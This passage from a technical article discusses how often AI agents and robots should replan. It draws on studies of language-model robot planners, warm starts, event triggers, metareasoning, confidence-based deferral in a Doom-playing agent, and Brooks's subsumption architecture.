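In the slower world, the best interval is about 149 seconds, and the agent spends 76% of its time on a good plan. Halving or doubling the interval lowers that share by only about four percentage points, so a rough estimate of r is good enough.

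In the faster world, the best interval is about 23 seconds and the share is 0.12. The agent is idle nearly half the time, and 63% of the plans are already ruined when they arrive. Changing T can't lower that 63%, because exp(−rp) depends only on how long the model thinks, so the designer has to shorten the thinking. At two seconds per plan, the best interval falls to about 8 seconds and the share rises to 0.60.

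The same assumptions give some idea of what Kinny and Georgeff's vanishing-target rule is worth. Suppose the agent notices at once, and at no cost, when a change ruins the plan it is carrying out. It also checks each new plan on arrival and thinks again if that plan is already ruined. Each round of thinking then takes p seconds and leads, with probability exp(−rp), to a good plan that lasts 1/r seconds on average. The useful share becomes:

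- U = 1 / (1 + rp exp(rp))

That is 0.97 in the slower world and 0.27 in the faster one, compared with 0.76 and 0.12 for the best fixed intervals. Real tests on observations miss some changes and raise false alarms, so 0.97 and 0.27 are upper limits for an agent that stands still while it thinks.

An agent that keeps acting while it works out its next plan can do better, though this causes some complications later. The formula also assumes that every change is unpredictable and ruins the whole plan, but a good plan can allow for predictable changes, such as an enemy walking at a steady pace. Finally, the formula assumes that a plan is good until something changes, while plans written by a language model are often flawed from the start.

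### Replanning when nothing else moves

As r falls towards zero, the best interval grows without limit, so an agent with a good plan that nothing disturbs should carry it out to the end. Wang, Karnik and colleagues tested language models in nearly this situation. A simulated robot arm had to sort objects into a basket or onto a plate, and nothing moved unless the arm moved it. The model wrote a list of pick and place actions with exact coordinates. Separate software turned each action into a path for the arm and rejected any path that led to a collision. The four tasks increased in difficulty, from putting coloured boxes in a basket to making a fruit salad, with rules about the order of the moves. Three models, GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini-2.5-flash and Llama-4-Maverick-17B, each attempted every task from 50 different starting layouts.

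Replanning after a failed action put all the objects in the right place more often than making a single plan did, in all 12 combinations of task and model. The average improvement was 21.7%, and seven of the 12 differences were statistically significant. Only the arm had changed the scene, so replanning was correcting the model's own mistakes, such as choosing a location where the object would not fit. It did not help the models follow the rules about order. This planner could replan only once, and only after an action failed, but a move made in the wrong order can succeed physically.

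Next, the researchers compared three control horizons: two actions, half the task and the whole task. All three planners also replanned whenever an action failed. The shortest horizon gave the best completion rate in 10 of the 12 combinations, but only two of these results were significant. Having so few significant results is weak evidence against frequent replanning, because with 50 trials each, two completion rates near 50% have to differ by about 20 percentage points to be significant. If the three horizons were equally good, the shortest would come first in about four combinations, so coming first in ten suggests a real but modest advantage. The planners with shorter horizons were also allowed more calls to the model. The researchers suggest that extra calls give the model more chances both to fix a plan and to spoil it.

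The three models are several generations old. Newer ones probably make fewer mistakes on tasks this simple, so replanning would have less to correct.

In *VLCP*, Naouali, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect with a newer model, GPT-5.5. The model writes a short program that controls a simulated robot arm. The program runs for 50 steps and reads the positions of the arm and the objects at every step. The model then receives new camera images, its previous program and the actions that program produced, and writes a new program. An attempt lasts 500 steps, which allows about ten programs. The system succeeded in 20 of 57 household tasks, compared with two when the model wrote one program at the start and the researchers ran it for all 500 steps.

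Replanning helped by letting the model recover from failed grasps, in which the gripper closed but the object stayed where it was. In the logs, 55 of 75 attempts to pick up an object and put it somewhere included a failed grasp. In 15 of those 55, a later program lifted the object, typically three programs after the miss. A program written once may miss the object and still move the empty gripper to the basket. Its movements are under closed-loop control because it reads fresh positions throughout, but it can handle a miss only if the model included code for that case.

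The size of the gap is doubtful, partly because each task was attempted only once under each condition. The paper reports that the confidence intervals do not overlap in any of its three groups of tasks, but they do overlap in the simplest group, where successes in six of ten tasks and one of ten give 95% intervals of 31–83% and 2–40%. The intervals for all 57 tasks together are well apart. A more serious problem is that the model was told to write a program for only the next phase of the task. If the single-program version received the same instructions, it had to complete the whole task with a program meant for the first part, so the comparison exaggerates the benefit of replanning.

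The two studies' headline results appear to differ, but in both, the agent did better with some replanning than with none. The sorting study's modest result comes from comparing closed-loop planners with each other, and all of them replanned after a failure because the arm's software reported it. In *VLCP*, the model isn't told when a grasp misses and can find out only at its next scheduled look. Naouali and colleagues tried only one replanning interval, 50 steps, so we don't know whether five programs would have done as well as ten, or whether twenty would have done better. This matters because the model took a median of 18.8 seconds per program, or about three minutes of thinking in a full attempt.

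### Warm starts

A planner that replans from scratch each time may contradict its earlier plan. It may start clearing the plate from the left, then switch to clearing it from the right two actions later. With a warm start, the planner is given its previous plan and told how that plan went. AdaPlanner used a warm start when it added a trip to the sink and resumed from the third step.

Wang, Karnik and colleagues ran their planners with and without warm starts at two control horizons, for a total of 24 comparisons. The warm start gave a better completion rate in 21 of them, 13 significantly, with an average improvement of 28.2%. The planner without a warm start did better in the other three, but not significantly. In some combinations, it failed almost completely.

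The researchers attribute these failures to the number of separate planning attempts that must all succeed. Suppose each fresh plan has an 80% chance of starting with two correct actions. An agent that replans after every two actions then completes a ten-action task with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%. An agent that makes one plan for the whole task risks a bad start only once. So without a warm start, replanning more often can make an agent less reliable, even when nothing in the scene changes. The warm-started planner is instructed to keep the remaining actions if they would complete the task, so a good plan can stay in place through any number of reviews.

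A bad plan can also survive replanning. The warm-started planners introduced new rule violations less often in 21 of the 24 comparisons, but in 16 they also corrected existing violations less often, six of them significantly. The models tended to keep the plan they were given, although the instructions told them to reason about it. Asking for a fresh plan after the same action has failed twice might avoid this, though none of these studies tested it.

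It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the old plan itself. The warm start also included a report of which actions had succeeded or failed, and the planner without a warm start got neither the plan nor the report. Knowing that a certain spot was too cramped for the mug may have helped more than seeing the old plan. A test that gave the model only the report would show how much the old plan adds.

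Robot planners that search by calculation also use warm starts, but they compare the old plan with alternatives. The planner that Zhang and colleagues use puts what is left of the old plan among 32 candidate sequences, predicts the result of each, and keeps the old plan only if it scores best. A language model that rereads its old plan has no such score, so it can keep the plan just because it is in the prompt.

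### When frequent replanning makes things worse

Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, found that a language model can replan too often even when its environment pauses while it thinks. They had Llama-3.3-70B write a plan every step, every two, four or eight steps and so on, or never. The model played Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game similar to Minecraft, and searched for a goal in a network, seeing only the part nearby. In both tasks, scores peaked at an intermediate planning frequency. In the network search, the agent that planned at every step retraced its path the most. Tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash and with a text adventure showed the same general pattern.

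The researchers split the cost of planning into three parts:

- C_plan = C_tokens + C_latency + C_noise

The first is the cost of generating text, and the second is the cost of delay, which is zero when the game waits. The third is the harm from changing course too often, which they write as C_noise = k f (1 − Q), where f is how often the agent plans, Q is the average quality of its plans between 0 and 1, and k is a constant. They did not measure this term, but it is reasonable to think that frequent replanning does more harm when a model's plans are worse. Their agents could see the previous plan when writing a new one, so a warm start may reduce this harm without removing it.

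*PilotRL* (2025) reports the opposite result. A smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, followed written instructions in BabyAI, a simulated grid of rooms, and did best when it updated its plan at every step. Updating every five steps lowered the success rate by 14.96% and lengthened the average route to 24.5 steps, compared with 18.2 when it updated every two. But this model had been trained to update its plan at every step, while Llama-3.3-70B had no special training for either approach.

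A study of driving shows how much the training method can matter. In *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, Yadav and Meisen (2026) used a neural network (not a language model) that plans a car's path for the next six seconds. They varied how long the simulated car followed each path before the network planned again. They trained one version only on recordings of real traffic, and another also on situations that its own earlier predictions had led to. The table shows the percentage of six-second drives that ended in a collision, in the nuScenes recordings of city driving and at a dense intersection in Frankfurt.

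| Seconds between plans | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes, recordings only | 2.98 | 2.69 | 2.49 | 2.53 | 2.74 | 3.95 |
| nuScenes, with practice | 2.91 | 2.49 | 2.18 | 2.06 | 2.00 | 3.10 |
| Frankfurt, recordings only | 1.43 | 2.07 | 3.19 | 5.88 | 10.13 | 14.04 |
| Frankfurt, with practice | 1.31 | 1.31 | 1.33 | 1.51 | 2.08 | 5.81 |

On nuScenes, both versions did best at an intermediate replanning interval, which was two seconds without practice and one second with it. In Frankfurt, the network without practice did best when it never replanned, and it crashed almost ten times as often when it replanned every half second. Computing time does not affect these results, because the simulation applies each new plan without delay.

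Yadav and Meisen attribute the damage to small errors that build up. Each prediction leaves the car slightly out of place. Recordings of competent drivers contain few examples of a car in that position, so the next prediction is a little worse. A car that replans twelve times in six seconds repeats this more often than one that replans twice. Practice teaches the network to steer back. The other cars in the test repeat their recorded movements and never brake for the simulated car, which may inflate the collision rates, but both versions of the network faced the same traffic.

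Something similar may happen to a language model trained mainly on successful runs when it reads a record of its own wrong turns, though these studies don't test that. *Planning as Descent* (2025) offers some related evidence from a different kind of neural planner. A version trained on narrow, expert demonstrations got worse quickly as the interval between plans grew from 1 step to 16, while a version trained on varied and clumsy ones held up much better. So the training data affect how well a planner copes with long intervals as well as short ones. The study recommends replanning every two or four steps as a compromise between success and computing time.

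### More plans or better plans

An agent that replans more often usually also thinks more in total, so any improvement may come from the extra thinking rather than from fresh observations. Zhang and colleagues separated the two effects in a simulation where a robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. Their planner, again not a language model, tries out candidate pushes in a learned model of how the block moves, then refines the best ones in a second round of search. Averaged over ten trained models, it succeeded in 33.7 of 64 tasks when it replanned at every step, 16.8 at every four steps, and 12.9 at every six.

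The researchers then gave the four-step planner as much computing per step as the one-step planner. It succeeded in 23.5 tasks with four times as many candidates, and in 34.2 with eight rounds of search instead of two. The second result is about the same as replanning at every step, so in this task a planner could replan a quarter as often and make up the difference by searching more thoroughly each time. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, and the uncertainty is about six tasks either way, so there may still be a real difference between the two planners.

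They also replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, which made the planner's predictions exact. Frequent replanning still helped: the planner succeeded in 60 tasks when it replanned at every step and 42 when it replanned every four steps. Correcting wrong predictions cannot explain that gain, because there were hardly any. Each replan was a new search, and it could cover later steps of the task because the block had already moved. Some of the same effect may be present in the sorting study, since a model that replans after a failure also gets a second try at the problem.

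For a language model, the comparable choice is between a few plans with long reasoning and many plans with short reasoning. Reasoning takes no time in Zhang and colleagues' simulation, but it does in a live environment. The formula for the useful share gives a rough estimate of how much better the longer reasoning must be to justify the extra time. With one plan-ruining change every 600 seconds, cutting the thinking time from 20 seconds to 10 raises the best share from 0.76 to 0.82, so the longer reasoning is worthwhile if it makes each second of acting at least 9% more productive. With one change every 20 seconds, the same cut raises the share from 0.12 to 0.26, and the longer reasoning would have to make each second of acting more than twice as productive.

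### Setting the interval for a language model

These results don't conflict, because replanning has several effects. A new plan can respond to a change in the world, repair a failed action, or give the planner another try, but it can also replace a good plan with a bad one. How much each effect matters depends on the task and the planner. In the sorting study, nothing changed between actions and the software reported failures, so there was little for scheduled replanning to correct. In *VLCP*, scheduled replanning was the only way to discover a missed grasp. At the Frankfurt intersection, the other cars kept moving, which should favour frequent replanning, but a network without practice made enough new errors to outweigh the benefit.

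Unlike Kinny and Georgeff's experiments, these tests of language models and driving did not count the agent's thinking time against it. If the clock kept running while the agent planned, short replanning intervals would look worse in all of them. The sorting study's scenes would stay the same while a slow model planned, but each extra plan would still lengthen the job. A car that needed 20 seconds to plan could not use any of the intervals in the driving study.

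A sensible starting point is to replan whenever an action fails or its target disappears, and to include the previous plan and a record of what happened in the prompt. If the agent also replans on a schedule, √(2p/r) gives a first interval when rp is small, where p is the planning time and r is the rate at which changes ruin plans. If the agent detects most ruined plans, r should count only the changes it misses, so the interval can be much longer. For example, suppose a model thinks for 20 seconds and its plans fail once every 600 seconds. If the agent notices three failures in four, the unnoticed ones come every 2,400 seconds, and the interval roughly doubles, to about five minutes. The designer can then test half and twice that interval on a live clock. If the shorter interval does worse even though the model answers quickly, inconsistent plans are a likely cause, and a better warm start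 or training at that frequency may help more than changing the schedule.

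## Deciding what should interrupt a plan

An agent that replans on a schedule often thinks when nothing has changed, and it can follow a ruined plan until the next scheduled look. The alternative is an event trigger, a cheap test that runs on every new observation and starts the slow planner only when it fires. Kinny and Georgeff's agent that replanned as soon as its target vanished worked this way. The designer has to decide which events deserve a test. The usual candidates are:

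- a broken precondition, such as a closed door on the planned route
- a failed action, such as a gripper that closes on nothing
- a lack of progress, such as a robot that has spent a minute in the same corner although every command worked
- low confidence in the model that chooses the actions
- a new opportunity, such as a shorter route, or part of the job turning out to be done already

### The conditions a plan still depends on

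Most changes in the world do not affect a given plan. PLANEX, Shakey's executor, could work out which ones did, because the planner STRIPS had proved in advance that each action would be possible when its turn came. PLANEX kept the statements used in those proofs. For a plan of n actions, Fikes defines a set of conditions K for each point in the plan, working backwards from the end:

- K(n+1) = the statements that prove the goal has been reached
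- K(i) = the preconditions of action i, plus everything in K(i+1) that action i does not itself make true

If K(i) holds and the actions work as described, action i and the ones after it will reach the goal. Before each step, PLANEX tested these sets from last to first. If K(n+1) held, the job was finished. Otherwise PLANEX carried out the action for the latest set that held, and if none held, it called STRIPS to make a new plan.

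Fikes describes a planned scenario, not a recorded run, in which Shakey must bring three boxes together. The plan is to go to box 1, push it to box 2, enter the next room, go to box 3, push it back through the door, and push it to box 2. On the way to box 1, Shakey bumps into a box that is missing from its model. It adds the box to the model, and PLANEX selects the same action again. Shakey then finds box 1 already next to box 2, not where the model had it. K(3) now holds, so PLANEX skips the first push and sends the robot to the next room. The door is closed, and none of the sets holds any more. STRIPS can plan to satisfy any of the sets, not just the goal, and it finds a route through a third room that rejoins the old plan at its last step.

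PLANEX can detect broken preconditions and one kind of opportunity, when a change in the world has made some of the plan's steps unnecessary. It would not detect a better plan unrelated to the current one.

Testing took a lot of computation because each statement needed a search by a theorem prover. PLANEX therefore arranged the statements in a table and tested each at most once per step. Many statements belonged to several sets, so one failure could rule out several sets at once. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson call the later version a triangle table in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*.

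The tests also relied on the robot's model rather than the world, so they could miss a failed precondition. In the scenario, the door is closed from the beginning, but the model lists it as open until Shakey gets there. The reliability of any precondition test depends on the observations that keep the model up to date.

### Parts that detect their own failure

Some of those observations have to come from the actions themselves. Gat recommends that the low-level routines that drive a robot should "fail cognizantly", meaning that each should detect its own failures. This is more realistic than trying to write routines that never fail on a real robot, and it lets another part of the system take over when one does. When Shakey's routine for going to a box made no contact with box 1, it detected the failure, took a picture and corrected the model. The simulated gripper in *VLCP* had no such check,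 so GPT-5.5 detected a missed grasp only at its next scheduled look. Checking whether the fingers had closed completely might have revealed the miss immediately.

A language model's plan doesn't come with STRIPS's proofs, so in *DoReMi* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) the language model writes the conditions itself. For each step, such as carrying a box to a table, it writes what must stay true during the step, such as "robot holds box". A smaller model then uses images to label each condition true or false every 0.2 seconds. If any condition is labeled false, the robot abandons the step and the language model chooses a new one.

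The best evidence for the value of frequent checks is a comparison of DoReMi with a version of Inner Monologue, an earlier system that replans only at the end of each step. Guo and colleagues gave Inner Monologue perfect information about the scene, which DoReMi lacked. A simulated humanoid robot had to move a box, with a 4% chance of dropping it each second. Both systems succeeded in 96% of attempts, but DoReMi took 37 seconds on average and Inner Monologue took 61, because its robot walked on to the table before going back for the box. When the robot had to avoid obstacles, DoReMi succeeded in 90% of attempts and Inner Monologue in 40%. At the highest density of obstacles, the robot had often already hit one by the time Inner Monologue received its information at the end of a step.

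These results depend on the image model. In a task with many food items, it gave the wrong answer in 35 of 138 checks, and DoReMi succeeded in 37% of attempts. After training on 128 labelled images, the image model was wrong in 7 of 138 checks, and the success rate rose to 91%. The language model in these tests picked its next step without reasoning at length. With a planner that takes 20 seconds, each replan would take longer, and some violations would not justify the delay.

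### When thinking is worth the delay

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed a rule for this choice, which Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, apply to replanning. The agent treats thinking as one more action it could take, with a value and a cost. Let b be what the agent believes now and b′ what it will believe after a computation c. In the notation of *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024), slightly simplified, the value of the computation is:

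- VOC(c) = E[max U(a | b′)] − max U(a | b) − cost(c)

The first term is the expected value of the best action after thinking, and the second is the value of the best action now. If no computation has a positive value, the agent should stop thinking and act. A computation that doesn't change the agent's action has no value, however much the agent learns from it.

Suppose a robot is heading for a door that may be closed. If it is closed, the robot will have to turn back and lose 50 seconds. A detour that avoids the door takes 15 seconds longer than going through it when it is open. A model could correctly determine from the camera images whether the door is open. If p is the probability that the door is closed, the robot expects to lose 50p seconds by going to the door and 15 seconds by taking the detour. If it knows whether the door is closed, it takes the detour only when necessary and loses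 15p seconds on average.

| Chance that the door is closed | Expected loss without thinking | Expected loss after thinking | Gain from thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.0 s | 1.5 s | 3.5 s |
| 0.3 | 15.0 s | 4.5 s | 10.5 s |
| 0.6 | 15.0 s | 9.0 s | 6.0 s |
| 0.9 | 15.0 s | 13.5 s | 1.5 s |

The gain is never more than 10.5 seconds, so a robot that stands still for 20 seconds to think always does worse than one that acts at once. A model that answers in five seconds is worth consulting if the chance is between about 0.14 and 0.67. Below that range, the robot should go straight to the door, and above it, the robot should take the detour. At 0.9, the plan is almost certainly broken and a trigger on preconditions ought to fire, but the robot can take the detour without consulting the model.

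Thinking delays the robot only while it has to wait for the model. If the two routes share their first 15 seconds, the robot can drive while the model thinks, so a 20-second thought delays it by five seconds.

Schut and Wooldridge used this rule to decide when their Tileworld agent should reconsider its plan, and it did better than agents with a fixed level of boldness or caution. Schut and Wooldridge assume that the agent knows how likely each kind of change is and that these probabilities stay the same. A designer seldom knows them, and estimating them for every observation would itself take time. The simpler triggers are rough substitutes for this calculation. A trigger that fires often without changing what the agent does is too sensitive.

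### Answers that can be cut short

The rule is easier to apply if the agent can stop thinking at any moment and still have an answer. Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, gave the name "anytime algorithms" to procedures that allow this. The agent can suspend and resume such an algorithm with almost no overhead, it gets some answer whenever it stops the algorithm, and the answers improve predictably with time.

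Dean and Boddy's example is a robot that sorts objects on a conveyor belt. A partition hides the belt until shortly before the objects reach the robot, and they arrive at irregular intervals, so the time for looking at each one varies. Suppose the robot identifies an object correctly 60% of the time after one second, 80% after two, 90% after three and 95% after four. If a second of delay is as bad as losing seven percentage points of accuracy, the robot should look for three seconds, because the fourth adds only five points. If the next object arrives early, the robot can stop after two seconds and still be right 80% of the time.

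They contrast this with one-shot procedures, which return nothing until they finish. If this robot's procedure were one-shot and took four seconds, stopping it after three would leave the robot with only its default action. One-shot procedures can still do well if the time available hardly varies and the designer has tuned them to it, or if finding a nearly optimal answer takes little time compared with the average time available.

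One-shot procedures also cause problems for a shortcut in Russell and Wefald's method. The shortcut values each small step of computation as if it were the last. The first second of a four-second procedure produces no better action, so the shortcut gives it a negative value and the agent never starts. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, call this assumption "untenable in general", although their Othello program used it and soundly beat a standard search method while examining far fewer positions. For a one-shot procedure, the agent has to weigh the benefit of the whole computation against the harm from the full delay.

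A reasoning model's trace behaves more like a one-shot procedure. The harness can stop it at any token, but the answer normally comes at the end. In *System Switch*, Bailo (2026) gave two models 600 questions about what to do in the first-person shooter Doom, with a limit of 4,000 reasoning tokens per question. Qwen3.6 failed to answer 13 within the limit, and Gemma 4 failed to answer 199. With missing answers counted as wrong, Gemma 4 scored 0.50, below the 0.57 it scored without reasoning. When the harness replaced each missing answer with the one the model gave without reasoning, the score rose to 0.61.

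That fallback guarantees an answer, but it discards the unfinished reasoning, so even 3,900 tokens of thought have no effect on the answer. The harness could instead make the model answer from what it has written so far, as Wen and colleagues do in their games. This would be an anytime method only if the answers also improved as the trace got longer. They may not, because a trace cut off while considering a bad move may produce that move. The designer can test for improvement by cutting recorded traces at several lengths and scoring the forced answers.

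### Confidence as a trigger

A model can also lose its way while every condition of the plan still holds. Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026), in *ReDAct*, watch the model instead of the world. A smaller model proposes each action, and the harness computes its uncertainty from the probabilities p that the model gave to the L tokens of that action:

- uncertainty = −(1/L) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L)

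If the smaller model's uncertainty about its action exceeds a threshold, a larger model makes the decision from scratch. Piatrashyn and colleagues set the threshold on 100 trial runs so that the larger model would step in about five times per run. They measured uncertainty in the action rather than in the reasoning because it better separated good steps from bad ones.

In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text, Qwen3-80B completed 81% of the tasks when GPT-5.2 made about 15% of the decisions. GPT-5.2 alone completed 78%, a difference that chance could explain. Calling GPT-5.2 at random moments, about as often, gave 77%, so most of the benefit came from having some help and a smaller part from its timing. In MiniGrid, a grid world with a locked door, the pair completed 95% and GPT-5.2 alone 99%. Neither world changes while the agent thinks, so the tests show how well uncertainty picks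 out decisions for GPT-5.2 but not whether its help would come in time.

ReDAct and DoReMi catch different problems. If the robot drops its box, DoReMi's check will detect it, but a model that has not received a new image will be as confident as before. If the model wanders from room to room looking for a mug, its uncertainty may rise even if it violates no condition.

A confidence trigger needs a model whose confidence is lower when it is wrong, and neither accuracy nor calibration guarantees that. A model is well calibrated if it is right 60% of the time when it reports 60% confidence, and likewise at other levels. A model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% for every answer is therefore perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. AUROC measures this ability as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence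 than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. It is 0.5 when confidence is no better than guessing and 1 when every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

Bailo measured all three on the Doom questions, using fast models that choose from a list of options in a single pass. The last column shows how much accuracy improved when Qwen3.6 answered the 30% of questions the fast model was least confident about, compared with a random 30%.

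| Fast model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Gain over random deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, base version | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.89 | +0.15 |
| Laya, typed-decisions version | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.77 | +0.05 |
| Kev 9B | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.61 | −0.01 |
| Strands Decider 2B | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.60 | −0.02 |

The four models are about equally accurate, but only the two versions of Laya gain from using confidence to decide when to defer. Good calibration does not help identify which models will gain either. Clef-Flash had a calibration error of only 0.10 but a middling AUROC of 0.68.

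Base Laya's accuracy rose from 0.56 to 0.75 when Qwen3.6 supplied 30% of its answers. Qwen3.6 alone scored 0.69, and the difference between the two could be due to chance. Bailo had picked the best fast model and the 30% rate on the same questions he used to measure accuracy, which inflates the result. When he picked both on half of the games and measured on the other half, the gain over random deferral was 0.13, with a 95% interval from 0.08 to 0.18. Shuffling the order of the options reduced the gain to 0.08. "Accuracy" here means agreement with a rule-based player that never chooses to explore.

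Base Laya's confidence distinguishes kinds of situation better than it distinguishes right answers from wrong ones within each kind. It is high in fights, where the model is nearly always right, and low when the right choice is to leave the level, where the model is always wrong. Among questions with the same kind of right answer, confidence separates right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.52. This is enough for deferral as long as some kinds of situation are much harder for the model than others.

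### System Switch in a running game

Qwen3.6 wrote a median of 1,300 tokens per answer, and the fast model makes a decision every half second, so Qwen3.6 could not take over 30% of the decisions in a running game. In the live test, Bailo therefore let one thought guide many decisions. The fast model keeps playing, and the reasoner starts thinking in the background when any of five triggers fires:

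- unsure: the fast model's highest probability stays below a threshold for three decisions in a row
- stuck: the player has moved less than 48 map units in five seconds with no enemy in sight
- blocked: the game could not carry out three of the last six commands
- loop: at least 80% of the decisions in the last 15 seconds were the same command
- novelty: the player has reached no new square of the map for 15 seconds

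In most versions, the reasoner's command then stayed in force until the game reported that it was done or impossible, the player suddenly took heavy damage, or 45 seconds had passed. These versions also gave the reasoner basic advice about Doom and barred it from choosing commands that the fast model kept repeating. A control version used the same triggers but always gave the command "explore", with no reasoning. The table shows averages over three games of three minutes each, with the typed-decisions version of Laya as the fast model.

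| Version | Map squares visited | Doors opened | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast model alone | 77 | 5.3 | 0.7 |
| Reasoner, no commitment to its commands | 61 | 5.0 | 0.7 |
| Reasoner with commitment, "unsure" trigger only | 66 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Reasoner with commitment, other four triggers | 83 | 8.7 | 1.7 |
| Reasoner with commitment, all five triggers | 83 | 8.0 | 1.3 |
| Fixed "explore" command, all five triggers | 83 | 9.7 | 2.7 |

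The player did not reach the exit in any of Bailo's 33 games. It covered as much of the map with the fixed command as with the reasoner, so most of the progress came from interrupting the fast model and sticking to a different course of action. The player died less often with the reasoner, but with three games per version, all on one map, the difference may be luck.

Detecting a failure was often easier than responding to it well. In the three versions that differed only in their triggers, 25 of the reasoner's plans failed, all at a closed door, and each time the game's report included a suggestion to open it. The reasoner chose to do so once. In 17 cases it concluded that the door needed a key, because it had read in the advice that some doors do and the game's description did not show which. Adding each door's lock status to the description might have fixed this, but more frequent or more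 accurate triggers would not have. The commands were also old when they took effect, with a median age of 9 to 29 seconds in the versions with both advice and commitment.

### Drift, constant interruption and dithering

A trigger can miss a change that happens slowly. Suppose a robot drifts one centimetre between checks and the trigger fires at five centimetres. The trigger will never fire if each check compares the robot's position with its position at the previous check, but it will fire at the fifth check if each one compares the position with where the plan says the robot should be. A trigger based on confidence can also fire late. In ALFWorld, Piatrashyn and colleagues found that the small model called for help mostly towards the end of long runs, as its uncertainty grew in the runs that were failing. By then it may have wasted most of its 50 steps. Replanning on a schedule as well limits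 how long a missed change can do damage, and the interval can be longer than an agent without triggers would need.

Triggers that fire too often cause the opposite problem if each alarm makes the planner start again. Suppose alarms come at random, λ per second on average, and a thought takes p seconds. The average time until the agent completes a thought without interruption is:

- (exp(λp) − 1) / λ

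The alternative is to ignore alarms until the thought is complete and then check whether the answer is still valid. If every alarm was real, an answer survives with probability exp(−λp), and the average time to a valid one is p × exp(λp). If every alarm was false, the first answer is good. For a model that thinks for 20 seconds:

| Average time between alarms | Restart at every alarm | Finish first, all alarms real | Finish first, all alarms false |
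|---|---|---|---|
| 60 s | 24 s | 28 s | 20 s |
| 20 s | 34 s | 54 s | 20 s |
| 5 s | 268 s | 1,092 s | 20 s |

Restarting is better if the alarms are real, because the old answer would address a question that has changed. If they are false, restarting can stretch a 20-second thought to more than four minutes. Frequent checks make false alarms likely. DoReMi checks five times per second, so if one check in twenty gave a false alarm at random, a false alarm would occur about every four seconds. Requiring three alarms in a row, as Bailo's "unsure" trigger does, would increase the average interval to about 28 minutes and delay a real alarm by only 0.4 seconds. The improvement would be smaller in practice, because an image model that misreads a scene once will probably misread it again a moment later.

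An agent that finishes every thought can also fail to make progress if it keeps switching between plans. In the door example, going to the door and taking the detour are equally good when the chance of a closed door is 0.3. If the estimate moves between 0.25 and 0.35 as people walk past the camera, the better route keeps changing, but it is never more than 2.5 seconds faster on average. A robot that needs six seconds to turn round therefore loses time whenever it switches. It should switch only if the new plan would save more time than switching takes, with some margin for errors in the estimate.

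In System Switch, the versions that stuck to the reasoner's commands also died more often, averaging between 1.3 and 2.0 deaths per game, compared with 0.7 for the fast model alone. Bailo suggests that a plan to explore keeps the player moving into areas with enemies, though he did not test this. The rule that heavy damage cancels a plan was meant for such cases, but it applies only after the player has been hit.

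## Dividing a robot's work between fast and slow layers

In System Switch, a faster model chose actions while the reasoner thought, so the player could keep moving. Robot builders began to divide work similarly in the mid-1980s. They disagreed at first about whether a robot needed a planner, and later about which part should control the others.

### Subsumption

*A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) describes a control system built from layers, each of which adds a new kind of behaviour. Brooks listed eight levels of competence, from avoiding objects (level 0), wandering (level 1) and exploring (level 2) up to reasoning about how objects behave (level 7). The designer builds and debugs level 0, then leaves it unchanged and adds the next layer on top. A higher layer takes control by replacing some of the messages that pass between the parts of a lower one, which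 is why Brooks called the design subsumption. If the higher layer sends nothing, the lower layer's messages go through.

Level 0 ran on a robot with a ring of twelve sonars. It worked like this:

- One module turns the sonar readings into a map of nearby obstacles.
- If something is straight ahead, another module halts the robot.
- A third module treats each obstacle as pushing the robot away, with a force that falls with the square of the distance, and adds the forces up. An obstacle one metre away pushes four times as hard as one at two metres.
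- If the total force is large enough, the robot turns and moves in that direction.

Level 1 picks a new heading about every ten seconds and combines it with a push away from obstacles, so the robot steers around them. Level 2 looks for a corridor of free space and steers the robot along it.

Brooks's robot wandered around a laboratory and a machine room for a few hours without hitting anything, although the people around it took care to move slowly. Two people could herd it through a doorway by walking towards it. When a higher layer of this robot is late, level 0 still responds to what the sonars detect, whereas Mario's default action is to repeat the last command whatever is in front of him.

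Brooks also allowed for movement during a slow computation. Level 2 stops the wandering while it looks for a corridor, but level 0 stays active and may still move the robot. A separate module therefore tracks how far the robot has moved since the observation, so that the robot can still find the corridor. The tests probably didn't challenge this arrangement much, because Brooks had not finished the camera-based corridor finder and used a simpler sonar-based one.

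### Herbert and Tooth

The most ambitious subsumption robot was Herbert, which collected empty soda cans in an office while people moved around. It ran more than 40 behaviours on 24 processors (Connell, 1989). Gat calls Herbert's abilities impressive but says it was very unreliable, with no record of it retrieving a can without a mistake. By the late 1990s no other subsumption robot had matched it.

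Gat suspects that subsumption had no good way to manage complexity, and quotes Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone, who tried it and reported their findings in 1991. They found that higher layers interfered with the internal workings of lower ones, so nobody could design the layers independently. A small change to a low-level behaviour, or to the vehicle, could mean redesigning the whole controller. Brooks had suggested that behaviours should communicate mainly through their effects on the world. This seldom worked for Hartley and Pipitone, because very similar situations could call for different actions depending on what had happened before. For example, a robot with a can in front of it may have just found the can or just delivered it. They also found that a low layer sometimes ought to overrule a higher one, which is the reverse of how subsumption works.

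A small robot called Tooth, completed in 1989, kept the layers, but its higher layers gave the lower ones inputs or advice instead of overriding their results. Tooth had two simple processors with about 2,000 bytes of memory each. It searched for foam coffee cups, picked them up and took them to a light bulb. Tooth and Rocky III, an outdoor robot with the same control method, ran dozens of trials without failing.

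The comparison is suggestive but not controlled. Gat acknowledges that Herbert had a much harder job and had to find its cans by vision. Gat had also designed the language that controlled Tooth. Tooth was seriously limited too, because giving it a different task meant rewriting its program.

### Three layers and what each may remember

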